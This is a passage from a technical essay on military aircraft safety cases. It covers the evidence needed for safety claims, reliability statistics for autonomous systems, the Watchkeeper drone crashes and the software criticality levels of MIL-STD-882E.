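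Each military aircraft type now has a single air system safety case, which also covers the ground equipment vital to flying it safely. Its main claim is that the aircraft is safe to operate and that the unit operates it safely. Airlines can use separate arguments from the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the operator because they fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Military flying varies too much for that, and the Military Aviation Authority has found that people often miss dangers that depend on both the design and its use. The Nimrod's duct was one such danger, because it was far more hazardous in an aircraft whose crew used the air conditioning all day.

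The safety case changes owner as the project advances. The official responsible for buying the aircraft owns it first and, before the main investment decision, must show that safety has influenced the choice of design. Whoever is responsible for test flying owns a separate case for the trials. Before the aircraft enters service, the main case passes to an operating duty holder in the organisation that will fly it. The same arrangement covers remotely piloted aircraft.

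Naming an owner is not enough. Baber already held formal responsibility for the Nimrod's airworthiness, but he told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed the tier of senior officers above him. It matters more that the owner now comes from the side that flies the aircraft and can ask a crew how they use it, though an owner without time to ask would be little better placed than Baber was.

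The reforms were also slow to change how people wrote safety cases. In 2016, seven years after Haddon-Cave reported, researchers working for the Military Aviation Authority found that many safety cases still dealt with equipment separately from everything else. Budgets also remain under pressure. In the 2026 statement *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, Stephen Wilcock, engineering director of NAD Group, the MOD's procurement organisation, acknowledged "significant resource challenges" and said they must not distract from safety.

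### When earlier data applies

In SMP12, the Ministry of Defence allows a project to base a safety case on existing data, including approvals by civilian authorities or other countries. If the data meets well-known standards, the project may be able to justify reducing its own analysis and tests. The project should discuss the value of data about previous use with stakeholders, including regulators where appropriate, and the contractor should show that this data applies to the updated system.

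This rightly puts the burden of proof on the contractor. A contractor that relied on the Nimrod's thirty years of flying would have had to explain why flights before 1989 were relevant to an aircraft that refuelled in the air, and why flights with new insulation were relevant to an aircraft whose insulation had decayed. It would also have had to show that the records could have revealed the hazard, because an absence of reported fires is weak evidence of safety if nobody was tracking fuel leaks.

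But another part of SMP12 comes close to the old assumption. For equipment already in service without a safety case, the MOD expects most of the hazards, and "most likely all" of them, to have been identified already. The Nimrod's designers, operators and maintainers had failed for three decades to deal with a hot duct beside fuel pipes. The MOD does require a review of the likely dangers even where its expectation is correct, and it lets the reviewer use defect records and anecdotal evidence. But a reviewer who expected the hazards to be known already might not have read the leak reports or listened to the crews, as a serious review would have required.

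### Systems with no record

The maker of the depot vehicle cannot argue that the vehicle must be safe because it has always been safe. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors that research and development should show how a novel system behaves. It also recommends the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", which is easier to follow before people become attached to a system.

That protection may not last long. If the vehicle works in the depot for six months without hitting anyone, its supporters may cite that record and ask why the army is still paying for trials. Even if six months is long enough statistically, the record may reflect the caution of soldiers who don't trust the vehicle and keep out of its way. They will probably become less careful as they get used to it. If the contractor updates the software every three weeks, the six months also cover eight or nine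 versions of the vehicle, whereas the Nimrod's designers made their three changes over twenty years.

Near misses are also harder to notice than a puddle of fuel. If the sensor detects a soldier at 8 metres instead of the claimed 15, the vehicle still stops with 1.3 metres to spare, and observers see a successful stop. The sensor's shortfall is visible only in the log. The contractor should therefore record the distance at every detection and treat a late detection as counter-evidence, even if nobody was hurt.

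The maker could also cite the sensor's record in another use. Suppose the same sensor has guided warehouse vehicles for two million kilometres without an injury. Warehouse staff wear orange vests, so the record would never reveal whether the sensor had learned to detect orange instead of people, as it had in the trials with the marked dummy. This is true even though the record sounds far more impressive than 400 trial runs. Under the rule in SMP12, the contractor would have to show that the warehouse record applies to soldiers in camouflage, and the quickest way to do that is to test the sensor with them.

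## How many failure-free hours a safety claim needs

A failure-free record is evidence that failures are rare, and a longer record supports a claim of a lower failure rate. If an uncrewed aircraft fails dangerously at a constant rate of *r* times per flying hour, its chance of flying *t* hours without such a failure is exp(−*rt*). An aircraft that fails dangerously once every thousand hours on average therefore has a 37 per cent chance of flying its first thousand hours without a dangerous failure, so a thousand failure-free hours would be only weak evidence against that rate.

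To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*, engineers need a run so long that an aircraft failing at rate *r* would complete it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting exp(−*rt*) equal to 0.05 gives *t* = 2.996/*r*, or about 3/*r*. For a squadron of ten aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year, this means:

| Claimed limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the squadron |
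|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 7 months |
| One per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 6 years |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 60 years |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 600 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the last figure to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly 950 years.

For equipment that acts only when needed, such as the depot vehicle's emergency stop, engineers count uses instead of hours. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Supporting a claim that *p* is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, takes 299 successes in a row. Even if the dummy had not worn an orange marker, the vehicle's 400 trial runs without a miss would have supported a limit of only about one miss in 134. At that rate, a vehicle that passes 100 people a day would miss about three people every four days.

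### The 1993 papers

Two papers published in 1993 showed how far such tests fall short of the strictest safety targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000.

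Testers could try to shorten the wait by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, five repairs cut a program's failures from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a computer receives one input a day and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 months. But a flight control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to cut.

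A third option is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, probably because programmers find the same things difficult.

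In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer with almost no prior opinion who sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure. They put the chance of it surviving another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. For a 90 per cent chance, the further period can be only a ninth as long as the record, or about 111 hours.

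Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy calls for sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed for safety from faults. A lower requirement takes fewer failure-free hours to support, and Butler and Finelli would class one failure per million hours as only "moderate reliability". But military fleets are small, so they accumulate hours more slowly than a fleet of a thousand airliners, which would collect 3 million hours a year if each flew 3,000.

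*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western civil aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice and do not ask for a statistical demonstration that software is safe. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good practice and independent checks, including statistical tests, but usually for systems with less extreme targets. The British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited never credited safety software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful demands would support that figure, and testing a reactor shutdown system that many times on a test bench is feasible.

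### How prior evidence can reduce the hours

The 3/*r* rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayes' rule can include it, but the assessor must then assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could defend such a detailed opinion. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that she can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

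Suppose an assessor has studied the squadron's aircraft and is 90 per cent confident that it meets its design goal of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. She wants 95 per cent confidence in the weaker claim of one per million hours. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the failure rate is exactly the design goal and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above one per million hours, where a bad aircraft is hardest to tell from a good one.

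Her odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of 2.11. After *t* failure-free hours, the odds are multiplied by exp((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸)*t*), which reaches 2.11 at about 755,000 hours. The squadron would need 151 years instead of 600.

The result depends heavily on her starting confidence of 90 per cent. If she were 50 per cent confident at the start, she would need about 3 million hours, as under the simple rule. At 10 per cent she would need 5.2 million. At 95 per cent she would need none, because the analysis would already have given her the confidence she wanted.

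Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had calculated that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving non-stop for twelve and a half years. Zhao and colleagues found that strong prior confidence reduced the distance to 69 million miles, while weak confidence raised it to 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reasonably concludes that the method can make testing feasible for developers who already have relatively high confidence.

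A novel system rarely justifies such confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A 90 per cent chance therefore requires eight earlier successes, each with a record long enough to confirm it. Zhao and colleagues suggest another source of confidence, a simple safety monitor that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Such a monitor is more promising for the depot vehicle's braking than for its vision system.

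The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, hours that are independent of one another, and no failures. The result changes sharply if failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed more than ten times as many miles as other methods required. The method cannot support a claim stronger than the design goal, however long the record.

A safety argument that is probably correct can still leave a large risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, consider an argument that a system will have no more than one mishap in a million missions, and give the argument a 90 per cent chance of being correct. If it is wrong and nothing else is known about the system, every mission might end in a mishap. The only defensible limit on the risk of a mishap in the first mission is therefore about one in ten.

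They recommend a more modest backup argument that is more likely to be right. If engineers could show that the system would fail in no more than one mission in a hundred even if the main argument were wrong, the limit would fall to about one in a thousand. Strigini (2025) used similar figures for newly certified airliners. For a novel military system, it may therefore be better to spend money on making a modest claim nearly certain than on refining an ambitious one.

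### What breaks the calculation in military use

All these formulas describe an unchanging machine in unchanging conditions. If the squadron installs new software every three weeks, each version flies only about 288 hours. Flying that long without a dangerous failure supports an upper limit of one such failure per 96 hours.

Engineers could carry over some of the old version's record if they had good reason to think the new version was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update made the car no less safe, the new version needs no further miles. If she is 99 per cent confident, it needs 19 million more. If she is 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The figure is higher because she had separate grounds for trusting the old version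 and knows only that the new one is probably no worse. She would do better to find direct grounds for trusting the update.

A new theatre causes a similar problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) modelled a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, assuming 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving would have added little. An army that moves the depot vehicle to a battlefield cannot claim even that much credit, because it has every reason to think the battlefield is more dangerous.

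A failure rate means little once an enemy can cause failures on purpose. Suppose the vehicle fails to see people only when they are under one pattern of netting, and by chance this happens in one in a million encounters. The claimed failure rate of one in a million is then true in peacetime. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can make the vehicle fail whenever he likes, and millions of peacetime encounters don't measure how hard the pattern is to discover. Having a hostile test team try to fool the vehicle would be more relevant, although this shows only what that team could find with the time and equipment it had.

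Failures shared across a fleet also make the record weaker evidence than its total hours suggest. If ten aircraft with the same software always fly together along the same route, their 3 million hours contain closer to 300,000 hours of different experience. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases, but the assessor must then judge how likely failures are to cluster. Clustering also changes the consequences, because a fleet that averages one crash per million hours could fly 10 million hours safely and then lose all ten aircraft in one afternoon to the same jamming signal.

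### Simulation

Simulated hours are easy to accumulate. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo's self-driving cars had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated distance is 36 times what RAND called for, but it would be sufficient evidence of safety only if the simulator reproduced everything on the road that can kill someone.

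A developer can measure how far to trust a simulator by running the same scenarios in simulation and in the field, then counting the runs where the simulator predicted a safe stop but the real vehicle did not stop safely. If 300 matched runs include no such case, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that this error occurs in no more than 1 per cent of runs.

That 1 per cent limit on the simulator's rate of missed failures applies to every claim based on the simulator. The vehicle's real failure rate could be as high as the simulated rate plus the rate of missed failures, so even after a million simulated runs without a failure, the real rate could still be 1 per cent. Showing that the simulator misses no more than one failure in a million runs would take 3 million matched field runs, and a developer who could complete that many would have little need for the simulator.

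The matched runs must also be a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the vehicle, and the developer must not have used them to tune the simulator. The depot vehicle's simulation met neither condition. Simulation is far better at finding faults than at proving their absence, because a simulated collision that engineers can reproduce in the field is useful however crude the model is.

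### Stress tests and similar systems

Software that passes a severe test may still fail a milder one. For example, a sensor that finds a man in fog may lose him in bright sunshine. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software lacks the continuity of a physical structure such as a bridge, which will hold a 30-tonne lorry if it holds a 60-tonne one. They valued stress testing mainly for debugging.

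Tests under hard conditions can support a numerical claim if engineers know how often those conditions occur. Suppose people lying in snow make up one in 10,000 of the vehicle's encounters. If the vehicle stops for 300 of them in a row, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent, so this condition causes at most about one miss per million encounters overall. Waiting for 300 such encounters to happen in normal operation would take about 3 million encounters overall. Engineers test self-driving cars with a more elaborate version of this method, called importance sampling.

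The saving is real, but the army needs a similar result for every condition that matters, including those nobody has listed. It can look up how often it snows at a depot, but not how often an enemy will use smoke.

Data from similar systems has a comparable weakness. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between two programs, or even between the problems they solve. They had no way to tell, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire one. Past data is most useful for parts, such as a brake unit, that do the same job under the same load in the old and new systems. It can justify some initial confidence in the whole system, but the Nimrod's thirty years of flying are a warning against relying uncritically on even the same aircraft's history.

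### Restricted first use and staged release

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can establish how safe a self-driving car is, but uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to allow that use. Restricting initial use could address this problem because it reduces the harm a failure can do.

Suppose the squadron flies only over an empty range, where no more than one crash in a thousand would hit anybody. A limit of one crash per thousand hours then keeps the risk of hitting someone to one per million hours. The squadron could support that crash limit in seven months instead of 600 years. Someone still has to justify the one-in-a-thousand figure, but the evidence would come from maps, fences and a device that ends the flight at the boundary, all of which are easier to check than machine vision. This is the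 best option available for a system with no history, though it provides almost no evidence that flying over a town would be safe.

A staged release uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further use before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. With the 1993 formula and a 10 per cent limit, 5,000 failure-free hours would justify another 556, or about 40 days of use by the squadron. If the squadron doubled, it would use up those hours in 20 days. Without prior evidence, each stage can add only 11 per cent to the record, which is far too slow for a useful rollout. Prior evidence from analysis and trials can justify longer early stages.

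Robotaxi companies have expanded in roughly this way. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. An army can do the same at its depots, but it may not be able to in a war, when it might have to send every vehicle in the same week to a new country, where conditions differ from those in which the vehicles' safety record was collected.

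Each stage also needs detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked for nothing or failed to brake for a real danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. If the depot vehicle's log showed only that the monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, assessors couldn't tell whether it had stopped needlessly four times, which would be a nuisance, or missed four people, which would be a reason to halt the release.

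## Watchkeeper: an uncrewed aircraft enters service with little history

The British Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drone had the same shortage of flying hours as the invented squadron in these calculations. It was 6.5 metres long with a wingspan of 11 metres. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) ordered it from the French company Thales in 2005 and bought 54. The MOD expected the first to be ready by June 2010, but problems that included certifying the software delayed them until 2014.

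The crew sat in a container on the ground and gave instructions mainly by keyboard and mouse, while an on-board computer flew the aircraft. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the computer controlled the aircraft from engine start to engine stop. For take-off and landing it took its position from a radar beside the runway or from GPS. It could also abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt (a go-around). If the radio link failed, the aircraft headed for an emergency landing site. If the aircraft flew too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow, the computer began a recovery manoeuvre and accepted no commands from the ground until it had finished.

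All of this followed rules that programmers had written. The software switched between fixed modes, such as approaching and slowing on the runway, when set conditions were met. No part of it had learned from examples, so an engineer with the code could trace why the aircraft had acted as it did. That should have made its safety case easier to write than one for the depot vehicle's vision software.

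There was also a service record for an older, related drone, the Hermes 450. The Royal Artillery had flown it, and it was similar in size to Watchkeeper and made by Elbit Systems, the Israeli company that designed Watchkeeper. But Hermes operators could take manual control of the aircraft, which Watchkeeper operators could not do. If an operator ever prevented a crash that way, the flight would count as a success in the Hermes record, even though a Watchkeeper might have crashed in the same situation.

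### The evidence at release

Test crews can fly a new military aircraft under a flight test permit, but the armed forces need a release to service before they can use it routinely. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) defines the release as the document that authorises service flying and sets the aircraft's definitive limits. Watchkeeper received its release on 28 February 2014.

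The safety evidence for Watchkeeper was thin in places. The companies had done most of the design and testing before the Military Aviation Authority had a certification process, so nobody had agreed at the start which standard the aircraft must meet. Elbit had reportedly designed it partly to STANAG 4671, a NATO standard for uncrewed aircraft. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), the regulator agreed in April 2012 to a tailored process, in which the MOD's project team matched existing design and test reports to a list of requirements. This resembles the "apologetic" safety case that the regulator now warns against, though the team had little choice once the aircraft existed.

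The regulator graded its confidence as none, limited, substantial or full. In September 2013 it gave Watchkeeper "Limited Assurance", a grade for designs with significant shortfalls or for projects the regulator had joined too late to oversee properly. It gave no assurance for the complex electronic hardware. Its main recommendation addressed the "lack of rigorous independent evaluation" of several items, including the monitor that chose between the two halves of the flight computer. The project team was to make sure the duty holder understood the risk. The recommendation was still open when the regulator audited the team's case on 10 February 2014, eighteen days before the release, and remained open in September 2016.

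The flight computer's software had a safety integrity level of 3, the second-highest of four levels in the international standard IEC 61508. In November 2014 the regulator listed concerns about the software's independence, its assurance levels and its "reliance on process evidence", meaning that the developers had shown more about how they wrote the software than about how it behaved.

Thales had been test-flying Watchkeeper from West Wales Airport, near Aberporth, since April 2010. Flight 164 took place in July 2012 and Flight 493 in January 2016. If the numbers run consecutively, Thales had made fewer than 493 flights by the release, without losing an aircraft. Even 493 flights without a loss would be enough to establish, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the loss rate was no higher than about one in 165 flights. At that rate, a unit flying once a day would lose an aircraft every five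 or six months on average.

### Two landing accidents from one flaw

The first loss was on 16 October 2014, when a civilian crew was landing aircraft WK031 at West Wales Airport. FlightGlobal reported that precautions the crew took because of the weather led the software to register a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The computer lowered the nose, as it would after touching down, and the aircraft hit the ground.

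Investigators reproduced the accident on a test rig with the real computer and software, and found the landing logic was flawed. The maker could have run similar tests before release, trying combinations of sensor readings, aborted landings and crew overrides without risking an aircraft. The Defence Safety Authority thought such tests might have revealed the hazard.

The regulator issued safety advice in February 2015. That November the army lost WK006 at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire to the same hazard, triggered by different conditions. A warning about one set of conditions that triggers a software fault gives a crew little protection against others. The inquiry also had to establish whether crews had known about the advice and applied it.

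### Two blocked tubes

WK042 crashed on 3 February 2017 during a trial of its de-icing system. An aircraft measures airspeed with a pitot tube, a forward-facing tube that collects the pressure of the oncoming air. The computer subtracts the pressure of the still air around the aircraft and calculates speed from the difference. WK042 had two pitot tubes of different designs, but moisture very probably blocked both after a long flight through cloud, sleet and rain.

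A blocked tube traps air at a fixed pressure while the outside pressure changes with height. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 35 metres per second at about 3,500 feet when its tubes block completely. Even if its true speed hasn't changed, the calculated speed rises to about 43 metres per second if it climbs 100 feet and falls to about 25 if it descends 100 feet.

When WK042's calculated speed was too high, the computer raised the nose or cut the power, and the resulting climb increased the calculated speed further. When a blockage cleared or the software rejected a reading, the calculated speed dropped and the computer lowered the nose. The aircraft pitched up and down about every 27 seconds until its true speed fell too low to keep it flying. The calculated speed was still well above that point, so the computer did not attempt a recovery, and the aircraft fell into Cardigan Bay.

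The designers had assumed that both tubes were very unlikely to block together, and that the software could detect and reject the readings from one blocked tube. But both tubes flew through the same cloud, which could block them at the same time. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had worked out how likely a double blockage was, how long it might last or what it would do to the aircraft.

Thales already had counter-evidence. On Flight 164, a blocked tube had made the aircraft level off repeatedly as it climbed. On Flight 493, the two tubes blocked at different times and were briefly blocked together. The software also failed to reject some readings that, according to a Thales technical note submitted as safety case evidence, it should have rejected. Elbit's code contained further conditions that Thales did not know about.

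The engineers who reviewed those flights had looked for cases where the software correctly rejected a bad reading, but not for cases where it failed to. The Defence Safety Authority concluded that this gave them "false confidence". It found no evidence that the faulty technical note contributed to the crash and did not blame the certification process, but it did count the lack of rigorous data analysis as a contributory factor.

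Thales had full access to the design data, unlike the MOD with its Chinooks. However, Elbit owned the design, and Thales could not copy or remove some of the documents. Access to evidence is of limited use if the company writing the safety case does not fully understand that evidence.

The crew could do little by the end, because they could not fly the aircraft by hand. They had one early warning at 10:39, more than half an hour before the crash, when a caution about the speed sensors appeared and cleared within 14 seconds. The instruction on the emergency card was to land as soon as possible, and one of the crew said so aloud, but the commander continued the trial because the caution had cleared. In this and both earlier accidents, crews tended to wait to see whether a warning cleared, because so many had cleared harmlessly before. Nimrod crews and engineers had similarly grown used to fuel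 leaks.

Another card included a warning that a speed sensor failure might cause uncontrollable pitching. The investigators could not confirm its source but believed it came from the Hermes 450's documents. If so, the older drone's history contained the right warning, but the Watchkeeper crews received it without the explanation that would have shown engineers what to test.

### A failed back-up and a tree near a school

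Seven weeks later, WK043 crashed into the same bay. The Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* describes a training flight that lasted only 20 minutes in fair weather, with Royal Artillery pilots under instruction from Thales. Inadequate training contributed to the loss. According to Janes, investigators believed that a computer failure had disabled a back-up component. A safety argument that relies on a back-up needs evidence that the back-up works when the main system fails, and that the crew can tell if it doesn't. The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) reported that the MOD grounded the rest of the fleet for four months.

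On 13 June 2018, WK050 touched down beyond its planned landing point and ended up in a tree near a school in Aberporth. Nobody was hurt. The Aviation Safety Network's *Occurrence # 212135* (2018) attributes the crash to a manual override during an automatic go-around. An action that is harmless on the runway can bring down an aircraft that has just begun to climb, so a stop button is not necessarily a safe fallback.

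The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on WK050 in response to a freedom of information request, but withheld technical details to protect its suppliers' commercial interests. These omissions make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the lessons of the earlier landing accidents had been learned.

By then the head of the Defence Safety Authority saw a pattern across the accidents, in which the makers and the MOD were "not fully understanding how WK [Watchkeeper] works" and were making too little use of simulation and flight data.

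### What the loss rate can show

The army lost five of its 54 Watchkeepers in less than four years. The Register, citing the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that the aircraft had spent only 146 hours on operations by 2015. Those hours cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, because they exclude training and trials, all five crashes happened in Britain, and three happened after 2015.

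The flight numbers give a better but still rough estimate of the loss rate. WK042 crashed on Flight 593. If the same series includes WK031, Thales had lost two aircraft in 593 flights, or about one in 300. With so few losses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 80 to one in 2,500. Even one in 2,500 is far worse than any airline would tolerate, so the estimate is good enough to reject a claim that losses were extremely rare.

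A flying record from one place is not good enough to predict losses in another. WK042 had flown less than 33 hours of a planned 6,000, so it was not worn out. The weakness that led to its loss was in a design that other Watchkeepers shared, and it mattered only in wet air. A fleet could fly for months in a dry Afghan summer without revealing that weakness, then lose an aircraft in Wales in February. The crash rate alone also does not measure the danger to people, which depends in part on what the aircraft is flying over.

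### Limits in place of evidence

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) calls a restriction that covers a gap in the evidence a "caveat" on the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority has found that safety measures added after an aircraft enters service often restrict what the armed forces can do with it. The MOD asks how caveats are communicated and enforced, and whether they add hazards. It also wants projects to plan how they will remove each caveat, and not to rush into adopting one to meet a milestone.

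Watchkeeper's emergency cards ran to 265 pages, compared with 80 for the army's Wildcat helicopter, and some gave puzzling advice. The crew was to land as soon as possible if some of the speed sensors failed, but if all of them failed, the card recommended gentle manoeuvres and a check of the controls.

Enforcing flight limits often depended on the aircraft's own sensors. Crews had to stay out of winds above 45 knots, but the computer calculated wind from airspeed, so a blocked pitot tube could make both readings false. The ban on flying in icing conditions similarly relied on the ice detector. The computer was supposed to warn of possible icing when humidity reached 95 per cent near freezing point, but at that temperature the humidity sensor could be wrong by nearly 5 percentage points. An aircraft could therefore enter a freezing cloud without warning.

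Precautions could also add hazards, as the weather measures on WK031 did. WK042's crew began the aircraft's descent to stay within the wind limit, and the cold aircraft passed through sleet and rain on the way down. It would have had to descend eventually, but a limit that is sensible for one hazard can still expose an aircraft to another.

Operating limits also need their own evidence. WK042 was within every environmental limit in its flight test permit when it crashed. The permit cautioned against flying in rain of 8 millimetres an hour, and the rain that day never exceeded 5. That restriction was based on the same overestimate of the aircraft's abilities as the design.

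The restriction on *where* WK042 flew worked much better. The trial took place in a reserved danger area over the sea, so the MOD lost an aircraft in the crash but nobody was hurt. However, the restriction provided none of the missing evidence about the speed sensors. Like the squadron's empty range, it made a crash unlikely to hit anyone, which can be enough for a trial but not for an army that wants to fly over towns or its own troops. It also could not cover the runway, where every flight begins and ends, as the accident at the tree near the school showed.

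Search teams never found most of WK042 after it crashed into the water, so its computer's detailed records were lost. The ground station had stored only part of the data, at four readings a second compared with up to 20 on board. In 2012 the project had justified leaving out a locator beacon partly because the crew was on the ground. That was a reasonable argument about the crew's safety, but it overlooked how much a new system's makers need to learn from each crash.

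### The end of Watchkeeper and the certification of Protector

After the WK042 crash, the Defence Safety Authority recommended a reliable way of determining airspeed in all permitted conditions. The aircraft already estimated its airspeed from engine power, pitch and air density, but used the estimate only to check the pitot tubes. Investigators used real flight data to show that airspeed could also be estimated from satellite position and heading. They also called for simulator tests of the whole system, clearer warnings, thorough analysis after every test flight, and independent specialists to review trial plans.

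Meanwhile, rules introduced in 2016 replaced the regulator's "recommendations", which a project could sometimes satisfy merely by considering them, with "actions" that have deadlines. The regulator can also issue a restricted type certificate, whose restrictions must appear word for word in the release to service, so the people who fly the aircraft learn of gaps in the evidence.

In November 2024 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced that the army would retire Watchkeeper as part of a package of cuts to ageing equipment.

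The American company General Atomics designed the RAF's Protector, a much larger drone than Watchkeeper, to meet STANAG 4671 from the start. Elbit had followed that NATO standard only in part. The RAF had flown Protector's predecessor, Reaper, for years without certification, under a restricted release, but the Military Aviation Authority granted Protector a full military type certificate in 2025. The certificate allows flight over populated areas, which an area restriction could not have justified. Protector was no less novel to the RAF than Watchkeeper had been to the army, but General Atomics knew what evidence the regulator would want while it could still change the design.

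## The United States: MIL-STD-882E and the testing of autonomous weapons

American defence contractors usually follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, in their safety work. The department amended it in September 2023 without issuing a new edition. The standard covers hazards from design to disposal and does not ask for a safety case. Its definitions and general requirements always apply, but its numbered tasks, such as a fault analysis or a safety assessment report, apply only if the buyer writes them into the contract.

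### How the standard decides what software needs

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate a hardware hazard by how severe the accident would be and how probable it is. For software, the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, quotes the standard's reason, which is that nobody can estimate software's reliability "in the same manner as hardware".

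Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident causes death or a loss of at least $10 million, so the destruction of a $10 million drone would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas the British standard counts only harm to people.

The standard calls software "autonomous" if it controls dangerous hardware and neither a person nor another device can intervene in time to prevent an accident. The software that fires a car's airbag is autonomous by this definition, because it acts in milliseconds. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for a person or an independent safety device to intervene. "Redundant fault tolerant" software can cause an accident only if something else also fails or gives a command. "Influential" software only provides information to a person, who makes the decision. The last category, "no safety impact", excludes even software that merely passes on safety-significant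 messages, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association.

Whitford (2015), in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, reproduces the matrix that turns these two ratings into a criticality level, where 1 is the most critical:

| Control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
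| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The level determines the work, and also the risk that the project must record if it leaves the work undone:

| Level | Analysis | Testing | Risk recorded if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
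| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

### Autonomous control with a catastrophic outcome

The depot vehicle falls into the top left corner of the matrix. It travels at 5 metres per second, should detect a person at 15 metres and needs 6.7 metres to stop. If its software misses someone, a supervisor watching on a screen has less than two seconds to realise this and press a button. Nobody can rely on the supervisor to react in time, so the software has autonomous control. Since a person the vehicle hits may also die, the level is 1.

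The maker has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. Whitford, a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, gives an example of a fault that code analysis is meant to find. A weapon has an "inhibit" command that blocks firing for 20 seconds. As one such period ends, the program starts to lift the block, but the operator sends a new inhibit command, which takes priority. The program sets the block again, then resumes the interrupted task and lifts the block, so the weapon can fire although the operator has just forbidden it.

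If the vulnerable moment lasts 10 microseconds in every 20 seconds (an invented figure), a new command sent at a random time would hit it once in two million attempts on average. Testers would almost certainly miss the fault. An analyst who reads the code and asks what happens when the two jobs overlap can find it without running the system.

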